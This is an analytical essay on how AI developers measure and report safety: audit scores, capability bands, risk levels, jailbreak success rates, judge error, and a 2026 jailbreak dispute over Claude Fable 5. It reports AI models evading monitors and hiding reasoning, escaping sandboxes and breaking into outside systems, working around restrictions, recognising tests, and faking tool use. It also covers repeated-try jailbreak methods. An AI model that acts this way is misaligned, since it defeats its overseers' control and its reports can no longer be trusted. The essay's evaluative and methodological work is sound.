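Anthropic also looks for bad behaviour that nobody has thought to test for separately. In its automated audit, one AI model acts as an investigator and tries to provoke another into misbehaving, for instance by posing as a user or inventing web search results. The investigator works from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, mostly written by hand. Claude Mythos 5 then reads each transcript and scores it on several dozen kinds of behaviour, such as cooperating with fraud or deceiving the user. Anthropic averages the scores over about 4,100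 sessions and gives 95% confidence intervals.

The judge scores nearly every transcript on every behaviour, so a conversation about pensions also gets a score for sexual content. The average for a rare harm is therefore low partly because it had no occasion to arise in most sessions. Anthropic warns that the absolute values are hard to interpret and says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

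Even comparing two models' average scores can mislead, because an average doesn't distinguish between a few terrible sessions and many slightly bad ones. Suppose the judge scores 4,100 sessions for each model. It gives the first model the maximum score of 10 in 41 sessions and a 1 in the rest. It gives the second model a 2 in 369 sessions and a 1 in the rest. Both models average 1.09, but the first needs urgent attention, while the second may only be a little too agreeable. Counting the sessions above some high score would show the difference.

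The judge is another possible source of error. Anthropic tests whether its models grade a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos 5.1 shows a slight bias of this kind, and is the first Claude model to do so since Opus 4.7. This could matter if Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 to judge its successors. Anthropic also lists seven blind spots in the audit, including very long tasks, conversations in languages other than English, and several AI agents working together. The confidence intervals don't account for any of these problems.

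OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent, and reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The overview doesn't give the number of flags, which matters because four flags against eight would be much weaker evidence of improvement than 400 against 800.

### What "Critical" means

A capability band summarises many results as one label, based on which capability thresholds the model has reached. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber security under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI says that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" and invent attacks that use them, without needing a person to direct it at every stage.

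Each part of this definition needs judgement. OpenAI has to decide how many systems are "many", which ones count as well protected, and how much help its testers may give before a person is directing the work. OpenAI gives no margin of error with the label.

Anthropic uses two tiers for the same danger. A model in Tier 1 can give meaningful help with known attack techniques but depends on people to carry out a large operation. A model in Tier 2 can run whole operations by itself, develop new offensive methods and adapt to keep its access. Two days before OpenAI announced its Critical rating, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but said it was "getting closer" to Tier 2.

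Mythos 5.1 is hardly a weak hacker. Given vulnerable copies of the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it built complete exploits in 222 of 410 runs. In another test it had to find flaws in open-source programs without hints about the target, and it reached the top grade, taking control of what the program did next, on 17 of them. Anthropic had still not seen it invent a new kind of attack. The two companies drew their lines in different places, so nobody can tell from "Critical" and "Tier 1" which model is more dangerous. (CVSS users had a milder form of this problem when "high" changed its range between versions.)

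The bands affect what the companies do. OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly during development, encrypted saved copies of it, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also describes a plan to limit access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first. Google uses its capability levels in the same way. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines them as levels at which a model could pose severe risk without additional safeguards. A band used to decide on safeguards resembles an SSVC result more than a CVSS score.

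SSVC's users can see which answer led to which action, but a high test score doesn't always put an AI model in the higher band. Anthropic asked a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual training against harm to run fake political campaigns on a simulated social network. The model's median scores in two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range that Anthropic associates with its upper tier for manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were too close to the maximum to separate models near the threshold, and because Claude simulated the people being manipulated. These are good objections, but they also mean that Anthropic had no test that could settle the question when it released the model.

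Expert opinion fills some of the gaps, but experts disagree about AI models much as analysts disagree about vulnerabilities. Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a catastrophic weapon, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or simple web searches) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two of the chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

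In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for Anthropic's November release, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers data, sees the numbers go up, and then decides by "vibes" whether they have gone up enough. Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions are good, but wants to know in advance what score would trigger the next biology threshold.

Even when a developer gives a number, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has a threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI research. One of its two reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below that threshold was that the company had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress due to AI. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 is also below the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November that the speed-up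 inside Anthropic was about 1.9 times, slightly less than a doubling, but possibly as much as three times.

### From "very low" to "low"

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses a word or two to summarise the risk that misalignment in its models will cause a catastrophe. In April 2026 it called the overall risk "Very low, but higher than for previous models", adding the comparison because the scale was too coarse to show the increase. On 24 July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the level to "low".

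No test score caused the change. Companies had recently disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cyber security tests. Anthropic said these had made it less certain, though it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower level. Outside evaluators had caught the incidents, which Anthropic's own alignment tests had missed.

The change was reasonable, because an incident that the tests missed is a reason to put less trust in all the good scores from those tests, even though the scores stay the same. Similarly, if a smoke alarm stays silent during a kitchen fire, its owner should be less reassured by its silence on other nights. Developers can reflect this loss of trust in a verbal level but not in a pass rate.

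The risk level can also stay the same when test scores change. LinuxArena tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task while a second model watches for suspicious activity. Mythos 5.1 escaped notice 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April. Anthropic kept the risk at "low", partly because it had begun using a stronger model as its monitor. Mythos Preview had escaped notice in up to 15% of attempts against the older monitor. Against the new one, Mythos 5.1 escaped notice in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Whether oversight had become weaker therefore depends on which reasoning setting one considers more realistic.

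Anthropic became less confident in August, and in September it released a model that was better at hiding what it did. Someone who followed only the words would conclude that its models became more dangerous in August and no more dangerous in September. Anthropic could have made the actual changes clear by stating the estimated risk and its confidence in that estimate separately, for example (with invented figures) "probably below one in 10,000 a year, but we can't exclude one in 500".

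Such numbers would be hard to check. Jacobs and colleagues could check EPSS because sensors recorded thousands of attacks each month, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "highly uncertain" for lack of historical data. Google still makes them to help decide which dangers to work on first. That is a good reason to make rough estimates, as long as nobody later treats them as measurements.

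### When the tests change

In September 2026 OpenAI replaced some of its alignment tests and reported Astra's results on what it calls "a new suite of alignment evaluations". Readers can compare Astra with Sol if both models were run on the new suite, but they can't compare Astra's scores on it with older models' scores on the old tests, so a trend over several releases ends where the tests changed.

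Statisticians who change the basket of goods in a price index calculate both versions for a while. Anthropic similarly scored its models on both versions when it updated the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version, but Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new one. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter. It is probably right, but then a new model's lead of three or four hundredths on this test shouldn't count for much either.

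A change of attacker had a larger effect. In the test on programming tasks, the original automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1, with both models using extended reasoning. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1, reversing the models' ranking. Anthropic will use the stronger attacker for its main programming figure from now on. A reader who compares the two rates for Fable 5.1 without noticing the switch will think the model has become six times as vulnerable.

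Developers have good reason to change tests when models reach the maximum score, old attacks stop working, or testers find mistakes. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used extended reasoning, and Anthropic published corrected figures. Many of Anthropic's tables carry a warning that results for older models differ from those in previous cards because of routine updates. A safety score for last year's model, like the vulnerability count for 2012, may change later. The safest comparison is between models in the same table.

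A developer that can replace its tests can also stop reporting the ones its models do badly on. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic did this. Reporting the old and new tests side by side for one release, as Anthropic did with the two attackers, would largely remove the suspicion.

### Counting incidents

According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most from May or June. A week earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

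If OpenAI publishes 38 cases next year, its agents may have become worse behaved. The company may also have run more agents, watched them more closely, lowered its standard for publishing a case, or begun to list as two cases what it used to list as one. If 19 cases came from a million tasks and the later 38 from ten million, the rate would have fallen from 19 per million to 3.8. All the biases in vulnerability counts apply here too, and no common list yet exists with rules for what makes a separate entry.

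Searching harder for problems can also add to an older model's record, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. One of Anthropic's testing partners noticed that Fable 5.1 had used a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, to read files outside it. The partner investigated and found that Fable 5 had already used the same flaw.

A falling count could mean that the models have become harder to catch. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when OpenAI's testers told it to. If the flags in the simulation of 54,000 tasks depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the improvement from Sol to Astra may only mean that the monitors missed more. Astra also did better than Sol on OpenAI's other alignment tests,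 so missed flags are unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Restrictions on the tests can also lower a count. Anthropic's internal evaluations can't produce incidents on real websites while they have no live internet access, however the next model behaves.

A low rate can still mean many cases. Anthropic's internal monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards, or starting helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. If the company monitored 50 million responses, that could be nearly 5,000 cases.

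A total also doesn't reflect severity. In July, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a controlled environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a simple count, this is one incident, the same as the sandbox case, which Anthropic rated low in severity.

A single well-described incident can be more useful than the total because it can show that a particular safeguard failed, and engineers can then test whether a repair works. OpenAI reran its safeguards against the Hugging Face incident and concluded that those in its public products at the time would have prevented it. A total is informative only if the developer also publishes how many tasks it monitored, how it found the cases, and its rule for including them.

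### Fuller reports and outside checks

Developers summarise partly because few people will read 200 pages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says model cards are meant to give "essential information". Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to many of its internal discussions and asked whether a draft of the system card's alignment section misrepresented them. The instructions it gave the copy explain that Anthropic also leaves things out to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information, drawing attention to ways of misusing the model, or publishing claims that it can't yet support.

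These reasons are legitimate, but a reader can't tell which of them explains a particular gap, and any of them could also serve as an excuse. Anthropic could still state how many requests a pass rate is based on, and OpenAI could still give the number of flags.

Two proposed standards, STREAM and Evaluation Cards, aim to have developers routinely disclose the same kinds of facts about each test. STREAM starts with tests of chemical and biological abilities. A common format would help most in showing what the developer counted, out of how many, and who judged the results.

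A developer can report its safety tests in detail even when some of the tests are poor. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had published about tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's entry on biology and chemistry for Claude 4 Opus notes a high level of detail and "10+ evaluations reported", while DeepSeek's entry for its R1 model is "None". This is a large difference in openness. But one of the tests listed for Anthropic asks a model to design pieces of DNA that get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic now doubts that the results show whether the designs would work in a living cell, and it plans to drop the test. This will make its reports slightly better, but an index that rewarded the number of tests would give Anthropic a lower score.

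Readers may also lack the most important information even when a developer reports more numbers. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts showed signs that the model had recognised a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, a reader can't correct the audit's other scores for it.

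Independent auditors could check things that no reporting format can reveal, such as whether a developer left out some of the tests it ran. Current audits are much more limited. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model for ten working days and ran a small number of its own tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It added that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. An auditor with that task would need the raw transcripts, the complete list of tests that Anthropic ran, and criteria precise enough that a model could fail them.

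## Measurement theory and experiments: what attack success rates and test scores show

An auditor with every transcript and a complete list of a developer's tests would still have to work out what the scores measured. An attack success rate depends on the attack goals tested, the number of tries allowed and the judge used to decide whether an attack succeeded, so two companies can report different rates for models that are equally hard to attack.

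### What a success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They treat a rate as an estimate from a sample. A red team tries a few hundred harmful goals to estimate how often attacks of some kind would succeed in general, much as a pollster questions 1,000 people to estimate the opinion of a whole country.

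A threat model specifies which quantity the red team is estimating. It needs a success criterion that defines which answers count as harmful. It also needs a distribution of goals (what attackers want, and how often) and a set of conditions, such as how many tries an attacker gets. If testers change any of these, they are estimating a different quantity, although they will probably still call it the attack success rate.

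Comparing two rates makes sense only if they measure comparable quantities. If 65% of patients survived for two years on a new drug and 40% survived for three years on the old one, nobody could conclude that the new drug was better, however many patients took part. Testers must also measure each quantity accurately, which requires suitable prompts and a good judge. A margin of error doesn't show whether either requirement has been met.

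### One try or 392

An earlier study reported that its new jailbreak method achieved 89% of harmful goals against a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the established method yielded one final answer per goal, while the new one selected the most promising of 392. Selecting from 392 answers comes close to counting a goal as achieved if any of them was harmful.

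If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With a 1% chance per try, 392 tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

| Chance per try | At least one success in 50 tries | At least one success in 392 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 99% | over 99.9% |

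A tester could therefore truthfully report either 1% or 98% for the same model. The 1% is the better guide to a single request, while the 98% is more relevant to an attacker who can keep asking and recognise a harmful answer. Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1 gave rates for both one attempt and 15, which is more useful than either rate alone.

The average attack success rate for one try isn't enough to calculate the rate for many. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80, while another has a 20% chance of complying with any of the 100 on each try. Both have a success rate of 20% on a single try. After 49 tries at each request, the first model has still complied with only 20% of them, while the second has complied at least once with almost 100%.

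Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they reran the earlier experiment with 49 tries under each of the model's settings. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate for 49 tries was much higher under some settings than others. The settings that the earlier study had concluded made the model more vulnerable did so mainly when the attacker had many tries.

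Repetition may also explain much of the apparent success of sophisticated jailbreaks. An earlier study gave each of 17 methods about 50 tries per goal and compared them with a baseline of asking once in plain words. Chouldechova and colleagues put each of that study's 160 plain requests to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50 times. For 83% of the requests, the judge rated at least one answer harmful. The earlier study had reported 31% for asking once and 88% for the best of the 17 methods, with most of the others below 60%.

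The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the small gap between them means little. Llama 2 is also an old model, so its results don't show how well current models resist attack. The experiment does show that a new method needs to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries before anyone credits its design.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss harmful answers and can flag harmless ones. Its true-positive rate is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. For a single try per goal, the expected result is

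reported rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that are equally easy to attack:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

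For system A, the sum is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46, and for system B it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, but a reader who knew the judge was 80% accurate on both systems would have no reason to suspect this.

A tester who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

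This gives 50% for both systems. To estimate the error rates, people have to grade a sample of the answers the judge graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals that account for the limited size of both this sample and the test. Error rates estimated from one model's answers may not apply to another's, since the judge may grade one model's style less accurately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore asks testers to justify using the same correction for several models, and warns that even a modest remaining bias can rank two closely matched models in the wrong order.

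*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making models that accept spoken requests refuse harmful ones, includes error rates for its AI judge. Human annotators and the judge labelled the same 500 answers. The judge flagged as unsafe 183 of the 186 answers that the annotators considered unsafe, and 43 of the 314 they considered safe. The two agreed on 90.8% of the answers, but the judge labelled 45% of them unsafe and the annotators 37%.

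The same judge would give much less reliable results on a safer model. If 2% of the model's answers were harmful and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the reported rate would be about 15%, and nearly nine in ten of the reported failures would be false alarms. As models improve, false alarms from a judge that was once good enough can come to make up most of the failures a developer reports.

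Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave a jailbreak a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an AI judge gave it 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic about AI judges than *SARSteer*. Its data set contains 6,642 human-labelled answers from four openly available models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. But people labelled only the answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. The two findings are compatible, because judges can be right about most answers and still be bad at sorting the flagged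 ones.

Answers flagged as suspicious matter most for an attack success rate, because they are counted as successes. The human labellers considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after a correction for false alarms.

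That attack relied on many tries, and each try gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a batch of 392 harmless answers will contain at least one flagged answer 98% of the time. An attack that never worked would then appear to succeed on almost every goal. Asking several judges doesn't reliably solve this, because on some requests the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. Collecting several flagged answers for each goal, instead of stopping at the first, made the results more dependable.

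### Prompts that test something else

Even if every response is judged correctly, an attack success rate can mislead when the prompts aren't harmful. The study of 17 jailbreak methods included ten prompts about political activities, which it described as prohibited by OpenAI's policy, and it reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts with the policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several asked only whether the model could help with a campaign task, so a model that replied "yes, what is the campaign about?" might count as jailbroken. In another category, one prompt counted as harmful asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

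Developers' own tests contain similar mistakes. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the score for avoiding hateful content fell from 0.943 for the previous model to 0.868. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations. It published the score with a note explaining this, but someone who collected only the scores would wrongly record a decline in safety.

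The scoring rule can also reward answers that take no judgment. In the R-Judge test, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether their actions were unsafe. According to *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 AI models with valid results.

Combining several abilities or habits into one test score creates another problem. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether scores on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, reflect a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three of the four relevant sets of prompts had become too easy, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. Only HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts with an average pass rate of 67%, still separated the 81 AI models well enough to study.

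Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the HarmBench results and tried to predict them from the rest. If a single tendency to refuse explained all the results, a statistical model that gave each AI model one refusal ability should have predicted the hidden results about as well as any other statistical model. Its lowest prediction error, measured by log-loss, was 0.322. Giving each AI model three separate abilities, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, reduced the error to 0.258.

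A quarter of the HarmBench prompts are requests for copyrighted text. A model that reproduced song lyrics and other copyrighted text but refused every dangerous request would refuse 75% of the prompts. A model that refused every copyright request but complied with 100 of the 300 others would get the same score. CVSS similarly gives 7.5 both to a flaw that exposes data and to one that shuts down a server. An overall score is a reasonable way to rank models for someone who would weight the parts as the test does, but few people would choose those weights.

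### Whether test results predict behaviour after release

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety tests, notes that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that test performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

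Comparing tests with real use requires access to users' conversations, which developers keep private. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) made this comparison in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysing about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They took real conversations with an existing model, removed its last answer and had the next model write a new one. An AI grader then counted failures of 20 kinds, from harassment to lying about tool use. After the new model's release, the grader counted the same kinds of failure in users' real conversations with it.

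For nine of the 20 kinds, they could also compare real use with the tests in OpenAI's system cards, which use difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

| Kind of failure | Unsafe answers to difficult test prompts | Unsafe answers per 100,000 in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
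| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The test rate is about 60 times the real one for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence, so no single factor would convert one into the other. The categories also rank differently, with violence second in the test and fourth in real use. OpenAI warns in its system cards that error rates on the test prompts aren't representative of ordinary use.

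A test could still be useful if it correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were on extremism, where they produced no unsafe answers from any of the models, although the real rate per 100,000 rose from 0.1 to 2.0, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the difficult prompts in seven, a difference too small to say with much confidence which predicts better.

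The simulation did not beat an even simpler forecast, that each kind of failure would be as common as it had been with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, and a test of its overall advantage gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no evidence of an advantage. It did better on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more and on three of the other nine, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change.

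Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates, measured on a logarithmic scale across three releases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as the predictions gives a correlation of about 0.87.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. When they removed those differences from the comparison, the largest remaining error was about 2.5-fold.

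Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, which makes it harder to adjust a method until it fits the outcomes. After the release, they improved the simulation before looking at the outcomes, then corrected two mistakes they found after looking. The p-value for the simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts was 0.13 for the original forecasts, 0.006 for the revised ones and 0.047 after the corrections. The simulation therefore showed no clear advantage in the only forecasts made entirely before the release. They disclose all this and don't treat the final result as confirmation.

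Their evidence on whether models can recognise tests is stronger. They asked GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test or a real user. It classified at least 98.9% of every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. A model that can tell the difference may behave better when it thinks it is being graded. Transformer, a news site, reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found so much awareness of being tested that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment.

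Outsiders can run a rougher version of the simulation on public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. The predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. The errors were far larger for failures involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in old chats. This is a serious gap because companies now use models as agents.

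Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. Their ranking agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models with the ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging conversations designed to elicit serious misbehaviour from a model. This is odd, because most WildChat conversations are short and some consist of a single greeting. A model's behaviour in everyday chats may give some indication of how it behaves when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failures, such as made-up facts, in which case it has the same weakness as HarmBench's. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right.

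Neither study tested whether a jailbreak success rate predicts how often real attackers succeed, or whether a model's score on a hacking or biology test predicts how much harm people do with it. Williams and colleagues counted answers that broke a rule, but didn't measure whether anyone was hurt. They used the same AI grader before and after release, so if it overlooks some kind of failure, the forecast can look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both too low. EPSS's forecasts, by contrast, were checked against what separate sensors recorded. The main comparison in Williams and colleagues' study covered only OpenAI's models, and left out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, and the company's programming agent.

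Very rare failures are harder still to predict. If a model fails on one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a billion requests from users would produce about 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some requests get a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more tries, and proposes a way to estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the probability that each test request produces a harmful answer. It measures how quickly the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of requests grows, and extends the trend from a test of 1,000 requests to a deployment of 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test requests, so a developer who leaves out a dangerous subject may still underestimate the risk.

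## A 2026 case: rating the severity of AI jailbreaks

A success rate summarises many attacks, but when someone reports a single way past a model's safeguards, the developer, and perhaps the government, must decide how serious it is before they know much about it. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed so badly about one such report that the public lost access to Anthropic's newest model for two and a half weeks. That dispute led Anthropic and its partners to draft their severity scale for jailbreaks.

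### The suspension of Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The same day it released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that it had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

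An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter that put both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including people living in the United States and many of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, this was the first time the US government had restricted an AI model in this way.

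Anthropic and the administration described the same jailbreak very differently. Anthropic called it potentially "narrow" and "non-universal", meaning it worked for only a few kinds of request. The administration stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said that fixing the problem or pausing access would have avoided the order. Two weeks later, when CNAS published its analysis, the two sides still hadn't agreed on how severe the jailbreak was.

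Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tested whether less capable models could do the same. Many found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Every model tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

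This is good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It would be stronger if Anthropic had reported how many tries the other models needed and whether its testers told them where to look, since recognising a flaw in a given page of code is much easier than finding it in a large program.

The answers in one report are also only a sample of what the technique might produce. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. On this view, a way around Fable's safeguards is dangerous because it could give access to Mythos's abilities, even if the first answers it produces are harmless. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Testers could settle the disagreement by trying the technique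 on increasingly dangerous requests, but that takes longer than 90 minutes.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. CyberScoop reported that this followed weeks of negotiation and came with new safeguards.

### What "over 99%" measures

The main new safeguard was a classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks some requests. Anthropic trained it to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

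This is like testing a patch. If a company repaired a flaw and the published exploit then failed 99 times in 100, customers would learn that the repair was fairly good, but not how many other flaws the program had. The remaining 1% may matter less here than it would for a patch, since Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

A block rate also needs a false-alarm rate beside it, because a classifier that blocked every request would stop the technique 100% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. If 100 of a million coding requests used the technique, and the classifier blocked 99 of them along with 0.5% of the rest, it would block about 5,000 harmless requests, roughly 50 for every request that used the technique.

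Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, as they did in Gray Swan's test, but Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Someone who tries Amazon's technique may therefore get much the same help as before, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the help was harmless, but it means blocking 99% of attempts doesn't reduce the danger by 99%.

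*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, independently verified the figure. Anthropic says, more vaguely, that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong".

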